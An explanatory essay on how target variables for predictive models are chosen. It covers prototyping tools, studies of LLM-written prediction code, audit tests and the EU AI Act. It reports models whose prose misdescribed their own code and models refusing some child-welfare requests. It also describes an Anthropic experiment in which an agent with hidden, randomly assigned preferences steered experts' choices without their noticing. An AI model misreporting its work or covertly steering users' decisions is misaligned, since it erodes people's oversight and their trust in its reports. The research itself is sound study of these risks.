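Tempo, built by Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues, is meant to reveal such problems earlier. A data scientist writes short, readable commands that state what to predict, for whom, when and from which features. The software quickly trains a model and shows how it behaves for different kinds of cases. It also shows a warning if five or fewer features predict the target almost as well as the whole set, since the model may then give experts only information they already have.

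The developers tried it on three projects. With a company that makes a browser extension, they predicted whether users would return to an open tab. A product manager saw the first results and proposed a more useful target, a return between one and five hours later, which was about as predictable. In a sepsis project, the aim was to predict which patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure. The model mostly picked out patients who had already received the drugs, so an analyst excluded those who had received them in the previous eight hours.

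The third project tried to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, using records of 7,537 people who had received care at home after a hospital visit. The first model had an AU-ROC of 58.5 per cent. A pharmacy expert found it unsurprising because it relied on heart failure, kidney disease and cancer. The expert wanted to know about preventable readmissions. The team then looked for causes within a single disease, starting with kidney disease. This reduced the data to 1,849 patients, and the AU-ROC was 51 per cent, barely better than guessing. The team never found a workable target, but they learned this before committing much to one.

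These cases suggest that quick prototypes help a team discard poor targets, but no comparison group worked without the tool, and its developers did most of the early modelling themselves. They say it remains to be tested whether the extra exploration produces better models. Faster prototyping could also make standard erosion easier, since a team can try many targets in an afternoon and keep the one it can predict most accurately.

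*Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents FairTargetSim, a program that shows how the definition of a "good employee" affects who gets selected. The user creates two definitions, using sliders to set how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint matter in each. For each definition, the program calculates a weighted score from real people's cognitive tests and labels 100 people "good", chosen at random from the top 15 per cent. It then trains a model on each set of labels and compares the gender, age, education and nationality of the people selected.

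The developers report that the differences are often large, though the random draw may account for some of them. A user could get a rough idea of how much by entering the same weights twice. The program contains no job performance records, so it can show that two definitions favour different people, but not which one finds better employees. An organisation could replace the sliders with its own managers' ratings or sales figures. The developers leave it to future studies to test whether the simulator changes how people choose a target.

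## What happens when a language model formulates the problem?

Tempo and FairTargetSim help people choose a target. A data scientist can also skip that choice by asking a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to turn a task description into a finished prediction program. The program will have a target and a set of training records even if no one thought about them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that over seven months people increasingly used its coding tool for whole jobs, including data analysis.

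### Eleven models and three tasks

Zhang and Coston examined what such programs predict. They tested for decision dependency because, unlike most faults in a target, it has a known fix. In each of their three tasks, the user needed to know how people would fare without help, but the records mixed people who had received help with people who hadn't. The child-welfare task was to predict which children would be reported to a hotline again within six months if nobody investigated. The other two were to predict what patients would cost without a care-management programme and what jobseekers would earn without a training course.

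Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of a request for Python code. Each version described the task, explained every column of the data and showed ten sample rows. One added no further guidance. Three explained in ordinary language how decisions might affect outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, but differed in how explicitly they defined "high risk". A fifth gave the target as a formula, with the assumption needed to estimate it. A sixth told the language model to train the predictive model only on data from people who got no help. The seventh included both the formula, with its assumption, and the training instruction.

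Zhang and Coston gave each of the seven versions to eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times for each of four datasets (two of them on child welfare), which produced 9,240 responses. They tested six of the models in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

A response passed if its code used a sound procedure for estimating what would happen to people without help. The code could train only on people who had received no help, with or without weighting them to represent everyone. It could also train on everyone, include the past decision $T$ as a feature, and then calculate $f(x, 0)$ for each new case, which predicts the outcome if the decision is to do nothing. In the earlier hotline example, this last procedure would correctly put group A's risk at 40 per cent.

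Some sophisticated code failed. One standard weighting makes the investigated and uninvestigated families equally representative but keeps both in the training data. For group A, it would give a risk of 25 per cent, halfway between the risk with an investigation (10 per cent) and the risk without one (40 per cent).

Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested, scored the samples using written rules, and nobody ran the code. One author also scored samples by hand and agreed with Claude's verdict on the code in 420 of 421 cases. They agreed less often on whether the model's accompanying prose showed that it recognised the problem (95 of 105 in the main sample from the newer models).

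### What the programs predicted

For the first child-welfare dataset, the table shows how many responses passed with no guidance, with the least explicit plain description, and with the fullest instructions.

| Guidance | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0 of 169 | 0 of 180 | 36 of 180 |
| None | Newer | 34 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 117 of 150 |
| Plain description | Older | 91 of 180 | 102 of 180 | 92 of 180 |
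| Plain description | Newer | 150 of 150 | 149 of 150 | 149 of 150 |
| Full instructions | Older | 176 of 177 | 180 of 180 | 179 of 180 |
| Full instructions | Newer | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |

Results varied widely between the models behind these totals. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 29 of the older models' 36 unguided successes in employment, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of the newer models' 34 in child welfare. GPT-6 Astra, although newer, succeeded on only 3 of its 30 unguided employment requests. With the plain description, three of the older models nearly always succeeded and the other three rarely did.

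The failures would also have had very different consequences. In the invented child-welfare records, screeners investigated about half of the children, and the average risk of another report was 30 per cent without an investigation and 10 per cent with one. A model trained on all the children would therefore predict about 20 per cent on average, when the screener needs a figure nearer 30. In the healthcare records, only 0.9 per cent of patients had been in the programme, so including them would barely change most predictions, though it could distort those for the sickest patients. The newer models had their lowest success rate in healthcare, where the mistake probably mattered least.

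Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because those records come from a famous job-training experiment that researchers have used to write extensively about the effects of such programmes. This explanation is plausible but hard to check. The newer models' responses contained names connected with the original data in 26 per cent of healthcare cases and under 2 per cent of employment cases, but a model can draw on a literature without naming it. The healthcare records derive from Obermeyer and colleagues' study, and a model familiar with that study would be more likely to warn about cost as a proxy than about decision dependency.

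### How much the plain description gave away

The newer models can do the right analysis once somebody describes the setting, so the risk is that nobody will. That ability is more reassuring for an analyst who already understands the problem than for one who doesn't, because the "plain description" contained a lot of help. It stated that outcomes might differ because "screening may have protective effects", that the model could learn from the screening decision, and that the finished tool shouldn't ask for that decision. Together, these remarks nearly describe the third acceptable procedure.

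Every plain description included them, so the experiment can't show how the models would respond to an analyst who explained only what the predictions were for. Someone who hadn't noticed the problem seems more likely to make that kind of request.

Even the unguided request contained a clue, since its explanation of the columns listed the counselling, home visits and other services that investigated families received. Of the newer models' 150 unguided child-welfare responses, 120 pointed out in prose that services could change the outcomes and make the records misleading, but only 34 had code that dealt with this. By Zhang and Coston's count, 57 per cent described the problem but did not address it in the code, compared with 40 per cent for healthcare and 14 per cent for employment.

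Of those 86 child-welfare responses, 63 also included a warning that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. The code followed the literal instruction, "Build a predictive model for re_referred", and a contractor who did that and noted the limits would have behaved reasonably. But the request also specified that the predictions would inform screening decisions, and anyone who ran the code without reading the warning would get the wrong quantity for that purpose.

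False assurances were rarer. Among the older models, the share of responses that claimed the right target but had the wrong code, or misdescribed their code, rose from 3.8 per cent with no guidance to 8.1 per cent with the plain descriptions. This is probably because a response can repeat the wording of a target's description even when its code does something else. Among the newer models, the share was only 0.15 per cent with the descriptions.

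### The missing assumptions

Training only on uninvestigated families assumes that no unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome. When Zhang and Coston told the models to use this method, the older models named any such assumption in only 2.4 per cent of their correct responses, and the newer models in 21 per cent. A response counted if it named one assumption, even if the method needed several.

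How often the responses mentioned an assumption depended heavily on the request. When the newer models received the least explicit plain description and had to find a method themselves, about 72 per cent of the responses eligible for this check mentioned one. An analyst who dictates the method therefore gets more reliable code from the older models, but fewer warnings about when the method fails. The analyst can address this by including the assumption in the request too. With the fullest instructions, the newer models' responses always mentioned an assumption.

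Asking a model to assess its own work helped, but the result depended on the wording, and an analyst has to know what problem to look for before asking. In a follow-up with the older models, Zhang and Coston asked each model how confident it was that its choice of training records avoided distortion from the services children received. When asked for a percentage, the models said in 306 of the 410 cases with faulty code that their approach made no attempt to avoid this distortion. They gave the same answer in 104 of the 830 cases with sound code. When asked to choose a phrase such as "somewhat confident" instead, the models often expressed some confidence in the same code that they had said made no such attempt.

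The study has other limits. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, and the models answered a single message and couldn't inspect the full data or ask questions. The study had no human comparison group, so we don't know from it how many data scientists would have passed the unguided test. Above all, every healthcare request kept cost as the outcome, so the experiment didn't test which proxy the models would choose.

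### When an expert works with an agent

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that having an analyst check what the model proposes may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out what caused what from data) to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists worked with Claude Code, an agent (a language model that can run programs and carry out a task in many steps).

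The cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), the board didn't define productivity, so the analysts had to. They faced four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, also lists:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
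|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes before and after farms joined | Levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Those that joined | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | Larger producers count for more |

Such choices can determine whether the service passes the board's test. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the service raises a farm's yield per hectare by 6 per cent and its operating costs per hectare by 4 per cent. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only $1.06/1.04 - 1 \approx 1.9$ per cent, so the service passes if the measure is yield per hectare but fails if it is yield per unit of cost.

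For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to concede if the data clearly supported the other option.

Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's preference for an option over its alternative raised the probability that participants chose it by 72 percentage points. Zhang and Coston report 92 per cent agreement on how to measure productivity, the decision closest to choosing a target.

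The agent's preferences on the analytical choices were enough to predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Arguing directly for one recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. An agent can therefore have a large influence on the final decision without ever mentioning it, by influencing what the analyst measures.

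More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Participants remembered most of their decisions correctly. So if an organisation asks its analysts afterwards why they chose a target, they may list their choices accurately but give a misleading account of where those choices came from.

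### Was it wrong to follow the agent?

Both options were defensible in every case, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. Someone with no strong view about how to weight farms may sensibly accept a reasonable suggestion. But indifference can't fully explain why participants followed the agent, because those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed.

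The participants worked on an invented problem for about an hour and, unlike a real analyst, could not ask the board what it meant by productivity. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The late registration probably matters little because the main effect is so large.

The agent also seemed to reduce errors. The Chinese news site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it. But only 11 people worked without AI, so the 55 per cent is six analyses. Those people had also chosen to work without it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even if the improvement is real, it concerns errors that a reviewer can identify. An analysis without such errors can still depend on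 a definition of productivity that its author hardly considered.

Expertise may protect people from some kinds of mistakes but not others. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they completed less of the test. In the Anthropic study, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two findings are consistent if expertise mainly helps people spot errors, because the Anthropic participants were choosing between two defensible options, neither of which was an error.

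### Many agents, one dataset

Language models can also carry out a whole analysis without a human, and they don't all reach the same answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents built on four models a dataset, a hypothesis and the main quantity to estimate. The agents had to clean the data, choose the variables and the statistical method, and report whether the data supported the hypothesis.

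The AI agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human research teams in similar exercises, according to a summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026). Switching models, or telling the agent to play a different kind of analyst, changed which conclusions were common. This was true even among the 86 per cent of reports that an AI reviewer judged sound. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a sharper version of the experiment, in which agents told to hold opposite beliefs often drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

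Bertran and colleagues had fixed the question and the quantity to estimate, but the conclusions still diverged. An organisation that asks an agent to find "good employees" leaves the agent much more to decide, so the results would probably vary at least as much, though this experiment didn't test that.

The variation can be useful because a team could have agents formulate a problem 50 times, then see which people every version selects and whose selection depends on the choice of target. Watson-Daniels and colleagues made that comparison for the hospital programme, and agents would make it easier. But agreement between runs is weak evidence that a formulation is right. All 169 of the older models' unguided child-welfare programs predicted the wrong quantity, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

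### What becomes of negotiation

At CarCorp, the data scientist's colleagues corrected him about high earners and supplied the rule about a score of 500. Their contributions varied in quality, but they came from people who knew things that weren't in the database. An analyst working alone with an agent has to supply all such knowledge, and Zhang and Coston's results show that a lot can depend on a few sentences of it.

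The agent can contribute arguments, but it isn't a substitute for the missing colleagues. It won't lose business if the dealers are unhappy, and it can't report what a screener sees in a family's home. If many organisations use the same model, the choices it tends to make could also replace the more varied choices people would make. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of a false consensus, in which separate teams appear to confirm each other's findings because the same model guided them all.

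The teams had weaknesses too. CarCorp's never debated its cutoff, and the selective labels in the coeliac disease project came to light only because one person was interested in biostatistics. The newer models' unguided child-welfare responses usually described a related problem. In the healthcare task, some older models' responses pointed out, without prompting, that spending reflects unequal access to care. In one check, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 6 of 30 responses and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4 of 30. The models may have been repeating a well-known finding, which wouldn't help with an unfamiliar proxy but would still help a hospital that had never heard of the finding.

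A model's response can also raise doubts about whether to build a tool at all. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 21 of its 60 unguided child-welfare requests, across both datasets, citing concerns about ranking individual children and families, and offered summary statistics instead. None of the newer models declined, so an organisation can't count on getting that objection from the model it uses.

Whether these warnings improve a project depends on what the agent does before it writes any code. Users can easily ignore a caution placed under a finished program, because the program already works. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the strongest case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Turner proposes standing instructions that make an agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Both ideas are easy to try, and either could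 have raised the question, missing from the unguided child-welfare request, of whether the screener wants to know a family's risk with or without an investigation. A fair test would randomly assign project teams to an agent that asks such questions or to an ordinary one, and then have experts in the field judge the targets the teams chose.

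## How can a target be checked before a model is used?

An agent can prevent some mistakes by asking a good question before it writes any code, but an organisation can also ask the question itself. Waiting can do harm. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection program called MiDAS for more than two years before it realised that the program had falsely flagged over 90 per cent of its cases.

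### Asking an oracle

Coston and colleagues sketch a list of questions for a team to answer before building a model. They illustrate it with answers a child welfare hotline might give.

| Part | What the team has to answer | Possible hotline answer |
|---|---|---|
| The task | What do staff decide, and what is a good decision? | Leaving a report alone is right if the child isn't at risk |
| Construct validity | Do the recorded outcomes capture what matters? | Only partly |
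| Internal validity | What evidence connects the features to the outcome? | Past neglect may raise the risk, and regular care from a grandmother may lower it |
| External validity | How do the people in the records differ from those the model will score? | Teachers and sports coaches had to start reporting in mid-2019, so later calls are different |
| Trade-offs | What benefit would justify the remaining mismatches? | Screeners have no time to read all the records, and a model could summarise them |

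In the part on construct validity, the team imagines an oracle that could answer any question about the future and decides what to ask it, regardless of what is in the team's database. The team then lists the outcomes it has on record and works out how each one differs from the oracle's answer, and for which people the difference is likely to be largest.

The hotline team would ask the oracle whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team's records show only new reports within six months and removals from home within two years. Reports can include families where nothing is wrong and miss children who are suffering. Families of colour and poor families are also more likely to be reported again, even when the true risk is the same. Removals are recorded only for families that the agency investigated.

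The sample question to the oracle is worded a little carelessly, because it omits the condition the screener needs, *if nobody investigates*. But Coston and colleagues later ask whether the decision affects the outcome, which would probably expose the problem.

The oracle question would also have been useful at CarCorp, where the target kept changing. The team might have asked whether a particular dealer would sell this person a car. If they had written that question down, they could have compared each new target with it, including the threshold of 500.

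### Why not use a checklist?

A checklist is quicker, but Coston and colleagues think yes-or-no questions discourage people from discussing anything difficult. They also object that most checklists are meant to establish whether a team has done everything it needs to do before release, which assumes that the model will be released. They call this attitude "deploy by default". Their own questions are meant to help a team decide whether a model is appropriate at all.

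A team can truthfully tick a box marked "we have considered whether the target is a proxy" after a minute's thought. It's harder to answer without careful thought when the form asks for which families the proxy is likely to be wrong. But an open question only helps if someone on the team knows the answer. The hotline answer about poor families depends on knowing how reporting works, which the team can't learn from a database. Black and colleagues' graduate students struggled even to state a target clearly, although they had studied machine learning.

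Coston and colleagues therefore want managers, front-line staff and community members to take part alongside developers. They also suggest publishing the answers and having an independent board review them, as ethics boards review medical research. They admit that reviewers have biases too.

### Do these discussions change decisions?

The 2023 protocol was only an outline. Kawakami and Coston's team then developed a fuller version with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups, along with some social work students. The researchers had approached 19 agencies, so the four that took part may have been unusually interested in the problem. The finished guidebook has 132 questions, 52 of them about goals and intended use. For one question, the people using the guidebook imagine that the tool improves its chosen outcome perfectly, then describe what new problems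 this might create elsewhere.

Because one meeting can't cover every question, the guidebook recommends 19 of the 52 questions on goals and lets participants add others. A facilitator runs the workshop and writes up the group's recommendation, the reasons for it, the work still to do and the main counterarguments. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments. An early version required everyone to agree before the project could move forward, but the researchers dropped this requirement because participants thought it was impractical.

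Getting people to speak honestly may be harder than choosing the questions. One front-line worker thought attendance should be compulsory, because otherwise busy staff would skip the meetings and the group would be self-selected. Some workers wanted to meet among themselves before presenting their views to managers. In one agency, analysts had already tried to talk their leaders out of a model for choosing fraud investigations because it would produce too many false alarms. They had found the problem without a guidebook, but they still needed their leaders to listen.

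Agency staff and advocates consider the questions important, but the evidence so far doesn't show that the questions lead to better decisions. Kawakami and colleagues describe how they designed the guidebook and say that the agencies planned to pilot it. They also cite research suggesting that organisations seldom adopt such toolkits.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) has had more practical testing. The research institute developed it over 18 months of piloting and produced it with the GovAI Coalition. Staff first give community groups an introductory session on AI, then discuss the proposed system with them, preferably while the problem is still being formulated. The toolkit explains how to run the sessions and report on them, but doesn't state how many projects changed as a result.

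### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Coston proposes a statistical test for discriminant validity, which doesn't depend on anyone speaking up. An analyst names one or more acceptable proxies for the goal and one outcome that the model shouldn't be predicting. For a law school, the acceptable proxies might be grades and passing the bar exam, and the forbidden outcome might be race. For a tool that diagnoses depression, the forbidden outcome might be chronic pain. The tool shouldn't mainly detect pain, because the two conditions may need different treatment.

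Let $f(X)$ be the model's score, $Y_1,\dots,Y_M$ the acceptable proxies and $\tilde Y$ the forbidden outcome, all of them recorded as yes or no. Let $\ell$ be a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the prediction and what happened. The model has the property Coston wants if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde Y, f(X))] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y_j, f(X))] \quad\text{for every } j.$$

The model's average error must be larger for the forbidden outcome than for each acceptable one. This condition allows the score to correlate somewhat with race, as even a good measure of academic success may.

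The raw scores can't be compared fairly, however. Suppose a model predicts whether a student's grades will be above the median, so its scores are mostly around 0.5, and suppose 93 per cent of the students are white. Measured against race, a score of 0.5 is a poor prediction for nearly everyone. But the score could still reveal race, if the few non-white students all had scores of 0.4 and everyone else had 0.5. Coston therefore first converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, by fitting an S-shaped curve

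$$p^{Y}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{A_Y f(x)+B_Y}}$$

to people set aside for this purpose. The numbers $A_Y$ and $B_Y$ differ from outcome to outcome. The comparison then concerns what somebody could learn from the score, whatever scale it happens to be on.

With a single acceptable proxy, the test has four steps:

1. Recalibrate the score to each outcome.
2. For each person in a fresh sample, subtract the error on the acceptable outcome from the error on the forbidden one.
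3. Rank these differences by size, ignoring the minus signs. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and subtract the ranks of the negative ones.
4. Calculate how often a total this high would occur if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. If the answer is 5 per cent or less, the model passes.

In an invented example with six students, the acceptable outcome is passing a course and the forbidden one is gender. The score is unrelated to gender, so after recalibration it gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of being a woman, and the squared error is 0.25 for each student.

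| Predicted chance of passing | Passed? | Error on passing | Error on gender | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 6 |
| 80% | yes | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 70% | yes | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 25% | no | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 15% | no | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 5 |

The total is $6+4+2-1+3+5=19$. Only two of the 64 ways to assign plus and minus signs to six ranks give 19 or more, so the probability is $2/64 \approx 3$ per cent and the model passes.

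Suppose the fourth student had a predicted chance of 80 per cent and still failed. That student's difference becomes −0.39 and gets the highest rank. The total falls to 9, and the probability rises to 22 per cent. The model no longer passes the check, although its average error is still lower for predicting passing (0.14) than for predicting gender (0.25). Six students are too few to support a firm conclusion.

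When there are several acceptable proxies, the analyst instead ranks each person's errors across the outcomes and checks whether the forbidden outcome tends to have the largest error. A computer then repeatedly shuffles each person's errors among the outcomes to show what chance would produce.

### Law school applicants

Coston tried the test on American law school records. The model used applicants' undergraduate grades and admission test scores to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam.

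The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 46 per cent of people and the best predicted for 2 per cent. It failed for race, which was recorded only as white or non-white and was the best predicted outcome for 91 per cent.

Coston also tested a model trained to hide race. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model, and were more closely related to each of the acceptable outcomes, but it still didn't pass. Both models would have passed without the recalibration step. Coston takes this as a sign that recalibration reveals information hidden in the raw scores.

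That may be right for the ordinary model. Its AU-ROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the first-year grades it had learned to predict. But the test has a weakness that recalibration doesn't remove, because an outcome is easier to predict when most people share it. If a score contains no information, the best prediction gives everyone the same probability. The average squared error is then $0.93\times0.07\approx0.07$ for race and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for above-median grades, so even a useless score would seem to predict race better than grades.

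Another of Coston's results suggests that this matters in practice. The ordinary model also did not pass the check for high family income, which about 8 per cent of applicants had. Its AU-ROC for income was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Yet for 92 per cent of people, its error was lower for income than for grades, and that is about the share who didn't have a high income. The result for the model trained to hide race could have the same cause.

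The problem can also let a bad model pass. Suppose 3 per cent of benefit claims are fraudulent and half the claimants are women. A useless score has an average error of 0.03 on fraud and 0.25 on gender, so it passes easily. A score that revealed quite a lot about gender could pass too. Dividing each error by the error of a useless score would make the comparison fairer.

### What a pass or a failure means

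Coston designed the test to make false passes rare. A model that predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well should pass no more than about 5 per cent of the time. The test does not limit how often a sound model fails, so a failure is inconclusive. The model may be predicting the wrong thing, or the sample may just have been too small.

If a model fails, Coston advises the team to collect more data first, and then to go back to the problem formulation. If the team instead kept training new models until one passed, a faulty model could pass by chance. With 20 faulty models, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is $1-0.95^{20}\approx64$ per cent. The team should therefore list all its candidate models in advance and apply a stricter threshold.

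The stricter threshold mattered when Coston tested COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The acceptable outcome was a new arrest within two years, and the forbidden outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. With two tests, the smaller probability had to be 2.5 per cent or less. For race it was 2.55 per cent, so COMPAS narrowly failed. Tables in the paper's appendix list the same comparison as a pass, so neither verdict deserves much confidence. COMPAS failed clearly on age, because its scores predict who is under 25 almost as well as they predict arrest, with AU-ROCs of 0.69 and 0.70. But under-25s are a minority even among the defendants with the highest scores, so lopsidedness may have contributed to this failure too.

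Even if COMPAS had passed on both counts, it could still have been predicting police activity instead of crime, because the test treats arrest as an acceptable measure of crime. Coston adds that the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

The hospital software that predicted costs is an even clearer case. Black and white patients had similar scores on average, so the scores revealed very little about race. A sound test of this kind should have found no problem with the scores, even though they understated how ill Black patients were.

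### The case for not predicting

Neither method specifies what to do when the evidence is weak. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the model should not be used in that case. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the hospital software.

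Wang and colleagues looked for seven flaws in each case. A target can differ from the goal, and a good prediction can still lead to a bad decision. The training data may come from the wrong population. Predictions of people's lives are often not very accurate, and errors can fall more heavily on some groups. People may have no real way to contest a decision, and some will learn to game the system. The researchers found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every case, and they doubt that better engineering can remove these flaws.

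They conclude that such systems are "illegitimate by default", and that developers should have to show otherwise by answering 27 questions before going ahead. It matters little if a travel company wrongly predicts that someone wants a holiday, but developers need stronger justification when the consequences are serious, people can't go elsewhere, or a government is making the decision.

Wang and colleagues use an imaginary example to argue that critics shouldn't have to prove harm each time. The state of "West Dakota" abolishes its minimum driving age and gives licences to anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. Wealth and neighbourhood predict risk, some families move house to improve their children's scores, and parents can't plan for when their children will be able to drive.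 Most people would reject the scheme at once. Wang and colleagues think existing systems seem more reasonable mainly because we are used to them.

The study's evidence is uneven. For one life-insurance tool, the support for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial, which the researchers attribute to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. They also chose the eight cases partly because the consequences were severe. The study therefore can't show that every such system fails, but it makes a reasonable case for asking developers to provide evidence first, since they have the data and outsiders usually don't.

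### Somebody still has to decide

Wang and colleagues report the objection that an agency which refuses to predict will fall back on human judgement or fixed rules, which also have targets. Human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and a judge or loan officer doesn't have to say what they are trying to achieve. Rules have similar problems. A legislature that wants to help "deserving" families may give money to those below some income, add veterans because they lobby effectively, and never check whether the money reaches the people it meant to help.

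Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test their rules if they wanted to, and that simple formulas are often about as accurate as machine learning. They also argue that people can keep debating fairness as they make decisions, whereas a model applies one fixed definition to everybody. This last argument may hold for a committee, but it's less convincing for a judge working alone.

Wang and colleagues' discussion of joint replacements shows how much depends on the comparison. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors had proposed predicting which older Americans would die between one and twelve months after a hip or knee replacement, too soon to benefit much. Passing over the riskiest 10 per cent would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but postpone 38,533 for people who would have lived. The freed operations would go to lower-risk patients, so fewer would be wasted overall. Wang and colleagues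 object that about four in five of the decisions to postpone would be wrong, but that figure leaves out the patients who would have surgery sooner. They object more convincingly that a prediction of death doesn't show who would benefit most from a replacement.

Institutions that decide against prediction can use broad categories or a lottery instead of leaving everything to individual judgement. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people instead of scoring each person's risk of death. People could understand and debate the categories, and work out roughly when their turn would come. For university places or research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Someone still has to choose that standard, so a lottery reduces the problem of choosing a target but doesn't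 remove it.

People have rejected at least one model before it was used. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have predicted how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. It was rejected partly because it wasn't accurate enough, and partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have given patients less reason to look after their health.

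Rejecting predictive models by default can do harm if the current method is worse. The hospital's cost model, despite its faults, would have selected sicker patients than those who enrolled. It would be fairer to ask the same questions about the current method. A child welfare agency could ask its screeners what they would want to know about a case if they could know anything, then check how often their decisions match the answer.

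### What each approach can find, and what it costs

| | Structured discussion | Falsification test | Burden of proof on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect | A gap between the target and the goal, even without data to measure it | A score that mainly predicts a named forbidden outcome | Claims without evidence, and decisions that don't need a prediction |
| Can miss | Anything the participants don't know or won't say | Errors in the acceptable outcomes themselves | Faults in the method the model would replace |
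| Who takes part | Managers, analysts, front-line staff and affected people | An analyst with access to the scores and outcomes | Developers, and someone with the power to refuse |
| Main cost | People's time | A finished model, and records of traits such as race | Studies that can take years, and the loss if a useful model has to wait |

Discussion costs money. Data & Society recommends plenty of preparation and two 90-minute sessions for each community group, with interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a payment to the host organisation. That is still cheap compared with building a model that nobody should use. Discussion can also happen before the agency has spent much, which is useful because, as Kawakami and colleagues point out, teams become reluctant to consider alternatives once they have invested in an idea.

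The test takes very little work if the records already exist, but by then somebody has built the model. Analysts also need people to tell them what to look for. An analyst can test a depression score against chronic pain only after a doctor or patient has mentioned that the two might be confused.

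## Do any rules make developers justify the target they chose?

Nobody has to consult an oracle or run Coston's test before using a model. Governments could require developers by law to explain their targets, and a few have begun to. The European Union has passed such a requirement, but it doesn't apply yet. The most explicit requirement dates from 1978, when US federal agencies told employers to explain why they chose the measure of job performance they used to check a hiring test.

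### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education, policing and public benefits. Article 10 of the current text requires these developers to have procedures for formulating assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Such assumptions are close to what Jacobs and Wallach call a measurement model. A company selling hiring software would have to state, for example, that it assumes first-year sales represent sales ability.

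The procedures must also cover design choices, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, the data's suitability, and possible biases. The article singles out systems whose outputs influence their own future inputs, as when a high risk score leads to an investigation, which leads to a removal. It doesn't specifically mention the more common case in which people's decisions shaped the records before any model existed.

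The developer also has to keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this file to give the rationale and assumptions behind the key design choices, state "what the system is designed to optimise for", and explain why the performance measures are appropriate. Neither provision expressly requires the developer to test whether the target measures what it should, or to compare it with another target.

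An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. For listed uses such as hiring and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, attributes the delay partly to problems with technical standards.

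The *Data and data governance guideline*, non-binding advice from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, says the standards on datasets are still being developed. Developers therefore don't yet know how much evidence a regulator will expect to support an assumption.

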